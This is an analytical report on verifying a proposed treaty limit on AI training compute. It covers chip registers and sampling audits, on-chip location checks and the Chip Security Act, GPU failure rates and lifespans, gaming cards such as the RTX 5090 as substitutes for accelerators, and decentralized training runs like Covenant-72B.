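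The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the timetable roughly follows the time a cluster would need to complete one.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

These deadlines are hard to reconcile with the 120 days that the treaty text gives states to submit a complete register. Both can hold only if the first register consists largely of what owners report and the authorities take up to two years to find the small clusters whose owners did not report them. That delay matters little for one cluster of 50 H100s, but it matters more if a state splits 5,000 H100e into 100 such clusters and later brings them together, which the draft forbids but inspectors could miss.

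The Day 1 target also assumes a lot of work before the treaty takes effect. By then, Scher and colleagues want governments to be tracking every domestic cluster above 1,000 H100e and intelligence agencies to be gathering their own information on other countries' sites. On Day 1, inspectors would go to the largest data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. A state that wanted to hide chips would have moved them before the inspectors arrived.

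### What would expose a false register

The strongest check on a register is a comparison with records that the declaring state does not control. Nvidia's sales records are such a source for China, and an inspector could test them by sampling. Suppose a state has bought 2 million accelerators and hidden 5,000, or 0.25 percent. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the maker's records and ask to see those particular chips. The chance of picking at least one hidden chip is

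1 − (1 − share hidden)^(chips checked)

A sample of about 1,200 chips would give a 95 percent chance of picking at least one. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors spot-check samples of sales data, partly because states would not want to open the full records.

Ordinary losses make the result hard to interpret. If 1 percent of chips have broken, changed owners without paperwork or had their serial numbers recorded wrongly, the same sample would include about 12 chips missing for innocent reasons and 3 that the state had hidden, and inspectors would have to follow up all 15. Treating broken chips as working until someone certifies their destruction helps from the first day of the treaty, but companies threw away some chips before anyone asked them to keep proof.

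Smuggling leaves a gap in the accounts of the country that bought the chips, rather than the country that now has them. If a Malaysian company bought 10,000 B200s and sent them to China, the makers' records would show 10,000 chips that are missing from Malaysia's register, while China's register could still match its own purchase records. To detect the smuggling, verifiers would have to combine every country's register and look for chips that appear in none of them. They would then know how many chips were missing worldwide, but would still have to prove where they went.

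For Chinese-made accelerators, the comparison hardly works. Scher and colleagues include Huawei's sales records among the sources, but a Chinese government that wanted to hide Ascends could alter both Huawei's records and its own register. Outsiders could then only compare the register with their estimates of SMIC's output and China's memory supply, and those estimates are far too rough to reveal 5,000 missing H100e.

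Informants may be the best source on deliberate deception by a state. Even a tightly controlled secret project needs engineers, suppliers and builders, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues propose protecting and rewarding those who do, and monitoring the black market, including repair shops, where unregistered chips might be brought for service. Chips are resold openly in China, so if the government wanted to comply, its police could start with the dealers that foreign reporters have already found, but a government that wanted the chips for itself could buy them from the same dealers.

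### How a chip can prove its location

Some newer chips can help to confirm where they are. A server at a known place sends a chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time the answer takes limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometers of the server timing it. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. To make the chip appear to be somewhere else, an owner would have to extract its key and put a copy there, or break the software that checks the key.

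*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30 Nvidia said neoclouds (companies that buy GPUs and rent them out) outside the US will have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates GPU locations from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, and adds that Nvidia gave no start date.

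An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia and not in Shanghai. It is too coarse for an inspector to identify the building, since a circle with that radius covers more than 1,200 square miles. The system also covers only a small share of the world's compute. Even if all of its roughly 100,000 GPUs were Blackwells, they would be little more than 1 percent of the total at the end of 2025.

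### What US law would require

As of early December 2026, no US law requires location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would come closest. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has said Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, though Nvidia's announcement two weeks later suggests he was right about the basic technology.

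On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law if it stays in the final text.

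The Chip Security Act may not lead to on-chip checks, however. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Pings that confirm a chip's location would qualify, but so would periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner could prepare for each visit. The objection seems right, and a case on Epoch AI's smuggling list supports it. A broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips among those that reached China illegally.

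### Why chips already sold stay out of reach

The requirement in the committee's text applies to chips when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. An accelerator that reached China in 2024 and stays in its rack would not trigger it, and neither would one that never leaves the United States. A US-China agreement would need to cover both kinds of chips.

Owners of existing chips would also have to install new firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with security patches to encourage this, but owners could decline the update, and someone who bought smuggled chips has a reason to keep them offline. Scher and colleagues also doubt that the security of current chips would hold up against a determined state, so they treat firmware tracking as a supplement that works mainly against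 individuals and companies.

Location checks could still narrow the search for old chips, since inspectors would not need to look for honest owners' chips that respond. But a missing response is ambiguous, because the chip may be broken, switched off or on a network without internet access. If 99 percent of 20 million H100e responded, the remaining 200,000 would still be 40 times what a violation might need.

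Adding secure hardware to existing chips could make the checks harder to avoid. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that retrofitting would take only one to two years if the chips are already tracked. But somebody has to find a chip before retrofitting it, so retrofitting would secure the declared chips but not the missing ones.

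## How long deployed chips stay useful

Field evidence suggests that data center GPUs last much longer than the one to three years commonly claimed, for example in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* (Sayers, 2026). If the claim were right, most of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 would have failed by the end of 2027, and a verifier could simply wait for missing chips to wear out.

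A chip fails when it develops a fault that nobody can repair. Its economic life usually ends earlier, when the owner would earn more by putting a newer chip in the same rack. A state that wants compute and does not need a profit can use the chip until it can no longer contribute to the work, which may be years after a company would have scrapped it. The depreciation period in company accounts is the number of years over which a firm spreads the purchase price. Accountants set it in advance from expected use, so it does not exactly measure any of these lifetimes.

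### What the failure figures count

The most quoted GPU failure rate, 9 percent a year, comes from Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) reports that Meta attributed 148 of those stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory, which works out to about nine per 100 GPUs a year. SpaceDaily reported this in December 2025 as an annual failure rate, but Meta was counting stops, and one GPU can cause several. Most memory errors also clear once the GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare and the job restarts.

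Other published figures also count very different things.

| Fleet | What the figure counts | Per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, 448 A100s over 895 days | GPUs replaced | 0.36 |
| Delta, 608 H100s over 146 days | GPUs replaced | 0.82 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from GPU faults | 3 to 5 |
| Meta, up to 16,384 H100s over 54 days | Interruptions from GPU faults | 9 |
| A 504-GPU cluster over 55 days | Failures of every kind | 22 |

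The replacement figures are the closest to a true loss rate. They come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzed its error logs. Operators replaced four A100s and two H100s, and Zeoli converted those counts to annual rates. The rates are imprecise because the counts are so small. Two H100 replacements in about 243 GPU-years are compatible with a true annual rate anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent. Delta's GPUs were also used less than an AI company's would be, averaging 51 percent utilization for the A100s and 41 percent for the H100s.

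Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran its GPUs harder. Zeoli reports that it kept 27,756 V100s above 80 percent utilization for five and a half years. He also reports that only 0.4 percent of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault the chip can detect but not correct. Total losses were presumably higher, because that figure counts only one kind of fault.

The range of 3 to 5 for Meta's later job is calculated from figures in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The job stopped 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, and faults inside the GPU caused about 32 percent of the stops. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 3 stops per 100 GPUs a year. Devices on the server's internal PCIe links, some of them GPUs, caused another 18 percent of the stops, and counting all of these raises the figure to 5. The figure of 22 for the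 smaller cluster is scaled up from the 17 failures that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded, using categories that include slow links and unreachable machines.

The highest estimate comes from much older hardware. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30 percent of the compute stock wears out every year. It bases this on an average time to failure of 2.8 years for the GPUs in Titan, an Oak Ridge supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. At that rate, more than 90 percent of GPUs would fail within seven years. But *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the same machine, counts a first failure in only 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs, or 22 percent. Operators installed some of those GPUs late, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The 2.8-year average may include only the GPUs that failed.

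### Which faults end a chip's life

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that need a reset, a repair or a replacement. It cites one study in which a restart fixed 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and another in which a restart fixed 73 percent of failures on 256 GPUs. The share of failures that destroy a chip is smaller than the remaining 77.3 and 27 percent, because many of those failures need only a reset, a new cable or a new disk.

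Memory faults were the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's later job, but they often leave the chip usable. On Delta, H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, but the chips' recovery mechanisms handled 92 percent of these errors. In one case, a server was out of service for 19 hours before a reset completed the repair.

Faults also tend to cluster in a few machines. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model's developers, who run thousands of GPUs, cut their daily failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by targeting recurring problems. Machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and the developers excluded them from large training runs. A state with hidden chips could do the same and use the worst machines for parts.

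A secret site would probably need those parts. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a study of recovery in inference systems, cites IBM's experience of hardware failures at 2 to 5 percent a month, many of which needed repair by the vendor. The site could not easily send a smuggled B200 back to Nvidia, so it would probably lose chips faster than a company with a service contract.

### When replacement pays

Cloud companies have kept GPUs for seven to nine years. According to Zeoli, Google and Microsoft retired the K80 at about seven years, Microsoft retired the V100 at eight in September 2025, and Google shut down its last P100s at nine in September 2026. All of these chips were still working. Alphabet's infrastructure chief said in October 2025 that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilization.

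The A100, launched in 2020, shows why owners keep old chips. Amazon first rented it for $4.10 an hour. By September 2026 the price had fallen to between $1.02 and $1.58, but power and data center space cost only about $0.40 an hour, so an owner who had already paid for the chip still made money on it. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch.

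A fair objection in late 2025 was that newer chips would soon make older ones unprofitable. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that H100s in data centers short of power would become uneconomic at any rental price once Nvidia's Blackwell chips were available in volume. It also argued that a resale market was unlikely to help, because the companies able to run used H100s were largely the ones trying to sell them.

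Prices have since risen, with one-year H100 contracts going from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that H100s could still offer the best price for training, while the largest models ran best on newer systems. HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026), a Hungarian report from October, cites market data showing used B200s selling at 158 percent of their original price. It also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that GPUs last at least eight years. Huang sells GPUs, so the rental contracts are better evidence than his estimate. But the contracts reflect a shortage, and a glut could still lead operators to retire many working chips early.

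Early retirement would not necessarily help a verifier, because a company that replaces five-year-old H100s may sell them cheaply, and a state looking for uncounted compute would be a natural buyer.

### What depreciation schedules measure

The public debate over chip lifetimes is mostly about accounting. The investor Michael Burry estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). He puts a chip's realistic life at two to three years, while Nvidia has defended four to six. The investment research firm Alpine Macro replied that new software had made the A100 two to three times faster than at launch, and that for inference a larger number of old chips can do the work of fewer new ones.

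Companies can also change their depreciation schedules when the hardware hasn't changed. IntuitionLabs reports that Amazon cut the assumed life of part of its server fleet from six years to five in January 2025. Zeoli objects to the timing of the usual schedules, under which companies record the same expense every year. For an H100 that cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, that expense is $6,667 a year, but the chip earned about $32,500 after running costs in its first year and should earn about $12,000 a year in years four to six.

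Treating a six-year depreciation schedule as a physical lifetime would remove the first A100s from estimates of the world stock in 2026, but that year CoreWeave signed contracts to keep renting them out until 2029.

### When a chip stops being useful to a state

A state running a secret program can ignore rental prices and do without the chipmaker's support. Nvidia dropped V100s from version 13 of CUDA, its programming software, in August 2025, but owners can keep using earlier versions. A program of a few thousand H100e can also afford the extra electricity that old chips need.

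Frequent faults would slow a training run but not keep it from finishing. At the interruption rate of Meta's later job, a run on 5,000 H100s in 625 servers would stop about 1.4 times a day. If age made stops ten times as frequent and each lasted ten minutes, the time Meta needed with about 100,000 GPUs, the run would lose about 10 percent of its time. The 5,000 chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run, the limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, in under three days at the speed their table assumes.

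Old chips may also become more dangerous with time. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, as Koopmanschap and Barten think it may, an H100 will contribute more to a violation in 2032 than it did in 2024. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* finds that a chip generation stays in frontier training for only about four years. That figure is a useful guide to how long leading companies use chips, but not to how long a violator could.

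### How many chips survive

If a fleet loses a constant share of its chips every year, then

surviving stock = sales × (1 − annual loss)^(years in service)

For one million H100s sold in the same year, this gives the following numbers.

| Annual loss | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years | Years until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 859,000 | 737,000 | 23 |
| 9% | 624,000 | 389,000 | 7 |
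| 20% | 328,000 | 107,000 | 3 |

A 3 percent loss is the highest that fits Delta's H100 replacements. The 9 percent case treats every GPU-related stop in Meta's Llama 3 run as a dead chip, which is too pessimistic for a well-run data center but could be about right for a secret site with no spare parts. The 20 percent case would require very poor maintenance or many owners scrapping working chips. Even *GATE*'s 30 percent would leave 28,000 H100s after ten years, more than five times the 5,000 H100e that might be enough for a violation.

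For chips bought over several years, an analyst has to apply the formula to each year's sales and add the results. If one million H100s were sold in each of three consecutive years and 9 percent of the remaining chips were lost each year, 1.71 million would still be working five years after the last sale.

The constant failure rate is the weakest assumption. Defective chips tend to fail early, and others may fail faster as they age. On Delta, most of the double-bit errors occurred while operators were still testing the machine. The H100 began shipping in 2022, so nobody has ten years of data on it, and the ten-year column is an extrapolation. Experience with V100s and old TPUs gives the extrapolation some support up to about eight years.

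### What slow losses do to a count

Most existing compute would keep working for years after production stopped. The world had roughly 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. If every fab had stopped making AI chips that day, about 14 million would still be working at the end of 2030 if 9 percent were lost each year, and 19 million if 3 percent were. At the higher rate, the 660,000 smuggled H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate would shrink to 412,000. A state that wanted to reduce compute faster would have to dismantle chips or switch them off.

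Mistakes in old sales figures matter for as long as the uncounted chips keep working. Epoch AI's model underestimated Nvidia's Blackwell shipments through October 2025 by about 460,000 chips. If a verifier had relied on the uncorrected estimate, about 395,000 of the uncounted chips would still be working after five years at a 3 percent annual loss, and about 339,000 after ten.

The loss rate is another source of error, and a state can exploit it. If a verifier expects 4 percent of a million H100s to fail each year and the true figure is 3 percent, the state could report 43,000 working chips as dead after five years without looking suspicious. If the verifier expects 9 percent, the state could hide 235,000. The treaty draft's rule on certified destruction would prevent this for declared chips, but a state can hide chips it never declared without reporting them as dead.

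### Whether growth makes old chips unimportant

The best reason not to worry about surviving chips is that the world stock of compute grows much faster than chips wear out. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. It projected 18 million for the end of 2025, and the real stock is running ahead of that. If the stock reaches 100 million, the 660,000 smuggled H100e would fall from about 3 percent of the total to less than 0.7 percent, even if none had failed.

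A shrinking share is reassuring if the main worry is a secret project overtaking the declared ones, because AI progress depends heavily on compute and the declared projects would have far more of it. It is much less reassuring if a fixed amount of compute is dangerous regardless of how much others have. At a 9 percent loss, the smuggled chips would still provide about 547,000 H100e at the end of 2027, more than 100 times the 5,000 H100e in question.

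The argument from growth fails in a production freeze, because the hidden share of compute stops shrinking. The share rises if the agreement also requires shutting down declared chips. For example, 660,000 hidden H100e beside 45 million declared ones would be 1.4 percent of the total. If the parties then switched off nine-tenths of the declared chips, the hidden ones would be about 13 percent of the compute still available to run.

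Scher and colleagues prefer to let monitored production continue, partly because new chips have large benefits. They suggest banning the production of new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. But a state is likely to have hidden the most chips under those same conditions, and a ban would end the growth that was reducing the hidden chips' share of the total.

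## Whether gaming and consumer chips can replace accelerators

A count of AI chips can miss gaming graphics cards even without secret production, stockpiling or smuggling. TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia's best gaming cards in the same kind of fab as Nvidia's accelerators, and shops sell the cards openly. Inspectors with full access could count every wafer, but most counts of AI chips would leave out the wafers used for gaming cards.

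Gaming cards would not show up in records of HBM sales or CoWoS packaging, because they use ordinary graphics memory soldered to the circuit board around the chip. Scher and Thiergart, and Koopmanschap and Barten, exclude everything not classed as an AI chip. This is safe only if nobody can do serious AI work with the excluded chips.

### An RTX 5090 next to an H100

The RTX 5090, Nvidia's most powerful gaming card, provides about 0.42 H100e. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists its speed as 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, but that figure counts 4-bit operations and assumes that the chip can skip half of them because they involve zeros. Without that assumption the figure halves, and the chip does only a quarter as many 16-bit operations as 4-bit ones. That leaves 419 trillion, compared with the H100's 989 trillion.

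The H100 figures below come from NVIDIA's datasheet, and the 5090's memory bandwidth comes from StorageReview's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Review*.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 419 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.79 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Fastest link to other chips | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 700 W |

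About 236,000 RTX 5090s match the arithmetic throughput of 100,000 H100s. The 5090s together have almost as much memory as the H100s (7.6 petabytes compared with 8) and about a quarter more memory bandwidth. They draw 136 megawatts, compared with 70 for the H100s, or about 230 compared with 120 if servers and cooling add the same proportion to both.

The 5090 comes even closer to the H100 on inference because it has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks. It can do about 1,680 trillion 4-bit operations per second, while the H100 does 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, its lowest precision. For a model that still works well at 4 bits, one 5090 has about 85 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed.

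Gaming cards' main weakness is the slow connection between them. The 5090 lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, so data leaves it at about a seventh of the H100's speed. A model too big for one card has to be split across several, which then spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits, fits on one H100 but needs three 5090s.

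### The 2024 study of consumer GPUs

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (2024), by Erich Grunewald for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, was the first careful treatment of the question. Grunewald simulated a Chinese effort to buy as many high-end gaming cards as possible through 2035 in three scenarios. In the baseline, the buyer imports cards legally and avoids provoking tighter controls. In the second, the buyer spends massive sums, which Grunewald considers implausible because the US government would react. In the third, the US enforces its rules better and the buyer has to smuggle some of the cards.

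A well-funded buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number by about two-thirds. The stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model using as much compute as Grunewald then expected GPT-5 to need. It would still provide at most a fifth of the compute he expected from China's own AI chips.

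High-end gaming cards are attractive because they cost less than a tenth as much as data center GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. But Grunewald estimated that a data center GPU would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025, and five times as fast in 2035. At the 2025 ratio, replacing 100,000 H100s for training would take about 300,000 gaming cards.

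The gap may be growing faster than that. One B200 has more than twice the H100's arithmetic speed, so it matches about five 5090s, though peak arithmetic is only a rough guide to training speed. Grunewald also pointed out that Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep gaming cards bad at AI, since it earns far more from data center chips, and that the company had already limited the AI performance of some cards.

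His conclusion depended mainly on whether China would have good chips of its own, because a buyer who can get enough domestic accelerators has little reason to use gaming cards. He correctly expected those accelerators to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. Huawei's Ascend 950 provides about 0.5 H100e, compared with the 5090's 0.42. But Huawei cannot make enough to meet Chinese demand, so buyers still have a reason to use gaming cards.

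### Export rules and refitted cards

The US tightened its chip controls on November 17, 2023. According to IAPS, high-end gaming cards need a license for export to China, but they qualify for an exception, at the Commerce Department's discretion, because Nvidia does not design or market them for data centers. Chinese buyers therefore had partial legal access and could get more cards through illicit trade. AleksandarK's *China Circumvents US Restrictions, Still Acquiring NVIDIA GPUs* less precisely describes the controls as a ban on exporting the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best gaming card, to China.

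The 5090's total processing performance is 419 × 16 = 6,704, well over the same 4,800 threshold at which the top tier of the 2023 controls starts. Whether it can legally be exported to China therefore depends on how Nvidia markets it and how officials use their discretion.

Chinese workshops refit gaming cards for AI work by replacing the memory chips or changing the card's shape to suit a server, according to news reports that Grunewald collected. A standard 5090 takes up three expansion slots, which wastes room in a rack. If a workshop doubled the card's memory to 64 GB, two cards could hold the 70-billion-parameter model that otherwise needs three. The refit makes the card more useful but doesn't make its arithmetic faster, so its H100e stays the same.

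There is little evidence of how much AI compute in China comes from gaming cards. Grunewald judged in 2024 that Chinese users were probably running small or moderate AI workloads on them, and cited reports that resellers were stockpiling refitted cards. Smuggled data center chips are probably a much larger source of compute. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e, equal to about 1.6 million RTX 5090s. Reuters found at least ten Chinese organizations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips in servers, which suggests that buyers with a choice prefer data center chips.

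### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, each chip processes part of a batch of data and computes gradients, which are proposed changes to every parameter of the model. The chips average their gradients, update the model and start the next batch, so they have to exchange data several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains.

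The time for one exchange over the internet is roughly

time = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed

where the 2 covers sending and receiving. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits each and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange takes about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 exchanges, so training it this way would take 5,000 years.

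One of the two main ways developers can cut the traffic is to exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before averaging its changes with the others. The researchers went up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut the traffic 500-fold with a small loss of quality.

Sites can also send less each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained over the internet. Each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each 14-bit entry therefore replaced 64 values of 32 bits each, or 2,048 bits, a 146-fold reduction. Each site stored what it left out and added it to later updates, so the information was delayed rather than lost.

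The cost depends mostly on the number of sites. Copies that train separately drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the compute needed for a given quality grows by

1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)

which is about 6 for 10,000 sites. A hidden program could pay that penalty, but it would need six times the hardware or six times the time.

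### The largest runs so far

The usual estimate of training compute for a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. Prime Intellect, the Psyche project and Covenant AI ran the three projects below, and INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, is included for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
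| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |

Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would allow. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent. Covenant-72B's sites computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so communication took only about 5 percent of their time.

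The run combined up to 20 participants at a time, but Lidin and colleagues expected each to bring at least eight B200s, so it does not show that gamers could have done the same. Eight B200s are more than 16 H100e, so every participant would already have had to register under the treaty draft.

The internet connections were probably unusual too. Lidin and colleagues report download speeds of no more than 500 megabits per second, but at that speed, downloading 19 updates of about 2 GB each would take ten minutes. The reported 70 seconds fits a limit of 500 megabytes per second, which is eight times faster and which few homes have.

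Volunteers with consumer hardware have trained much smaller models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one volunteer run that took 22 days and would have taken more than three months on eight V100s. The whole volunteer network was therefore equal to about 33 V100s, or four H100s. A public run in 2025 trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters by splitting it between participants, so that no card had to hold all of it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that the promising results are mostly for models with a few billion parameters.

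Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as at the frontier, but from a tiny base. The largest at the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, then among the largest models. Epoch AI expects internet training to stay behind the frontier this decade because organizers will struggle to gather enough hardware. It is fairly optimistic that bandwidth will not be the limit.

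### Cards in a hall and cards in homes

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between big companies that link their own distant data centers and communities that train models over the internet. Similarly, a state could buy gaming cards in bulk for a server hall or try to pool the cards already in people's homes.

A hall full of gaming cards is the more serious risk. About 11,800 RTX 5090s can do as much arithmetic as 5,000 H100s, which might be enough for a violation. At less than a tenth of the price of an H100 each, they would cost under $40 million before servers and buildings. If an H100 trained at 30 percent of its peak speed and each gaming card did a third as much work as an H100, in line with Grunewald's estimate, the hall could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about ten days. It could also serve large models to many users, since each group of cards can work on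 its own requests.

But gaming cards make a hall easier to detect by satellite. Including overhead, 11,800 of them draw about 12 megawatts, twice as much as 5,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, so a hall of gaming cards would be just above the limit and a hall of H100s well below it. Splitting the gaming hall in two would put each half below the limit but slow communication between them.

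The purchase would be the other clue, because a single order for thousands of cards would stand out. Nvidia's driver license prohibits data center use of its gaming cards, and Grunewald recommends that sellers watch for such buyers. A patient buyer who used many resellers would be much harder to spot. Nvidia sells its chips to companies that build the cards, which sell to distributors and shops, so nobody has a record connecting each chip to its final owner.

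Pooling home computers would leave almost no physical trace, since one gaming PC draws less than a kilowatt, about as much as a small heater. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that rate would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ after the sixfold penalty for 10,000 sites. Even that overstates what home computers could do for training, because Folding@home could give each volunteer a separate piece of work, whereas training has to keep combining the pieces. Ordinary training also needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 32 GB card can train a model of only about 2 billion parameters unless volunteers split the model between them.

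Homes are better suited to work that needs little coordination. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to generate practice answers for improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and generating them took about four times as much compute as the training itself. For inference, BigScience's *Petals* splits a large model across volunteers' computers and reports up to 6 tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter model. That is fast enough for one person to chat with but far too slow for a large deployment, because every token has to pass through the whole chain of homes.

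A state would struggle to keep such a pool secret. It would have to persuade thousands of owners to cooperate or take over their computers without their knowledge, and either way somebody might notice. Covenant AI's participants coordinated on a public blockchain, where anyone could count at least 70 of them.

Small machines built for AI also make it harder to separate consumer chips from accelerators. In October 2026, NVIDIA published a guide to running frontier-class models on eight linked DGX Sparks, desktop computers it sells specifically for AI (NVIDIA, 2026). An analyst who counts data center chips and ignores gaming cards would still have to decide whether to count the Sparks.

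### What wider coverage would cost

The treaty draft's limit of 16 H100e per cluster equals about 38 RTX 5090s. If the draft's definition of AI chips included gaming cards, some animation studios and large gaming venues would have to register, but households would not. Registration would inconvenience these businesses but hardly intrude on private life.

Refitted cards are a reason to limit memory as well as arithmetic. If both limits were set at the equivalent of 16 H100s, the arithmetic limit would apply from 38 standard 5090s and the memory limit from 40. If each 5090 were refitted with 64 GB, the memory limit would apply from 20 cards, while the arithmetic limit would still apply only from 38.

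Someone could spread cards among many sites that each stay below the limit on cluster size. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that training over slow connections weakens rules based on cluster size, and recommends chip tracking, whistleblower protections and memory limits. These remedies work better for accelerators than for gaming cards, because tracking a gaming card means tracking the person who bought it.

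*The Closing Window* (2026) discusses lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, and acknowledges that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. It also suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers. A Covenant-72B participant sending 2 GB every 21 minutes would upload about 135 GB a day, which is very unusual for a home. But a provider could find that pattern only by monitoring every customer, and some would also upload large amounts when backing up videos. Competent adversaries might also disguise their traffic.

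*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the strongest skeptical argument, Mueller's view that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it in general would require total control of computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. This argument is persuasive against any rule that has to cover every household's card, but much weaker against a rule aimed at thousands of H100e, because the easiest way to assemble that much compute is still to put the cards in a few buildings, where inspectors can look for them.

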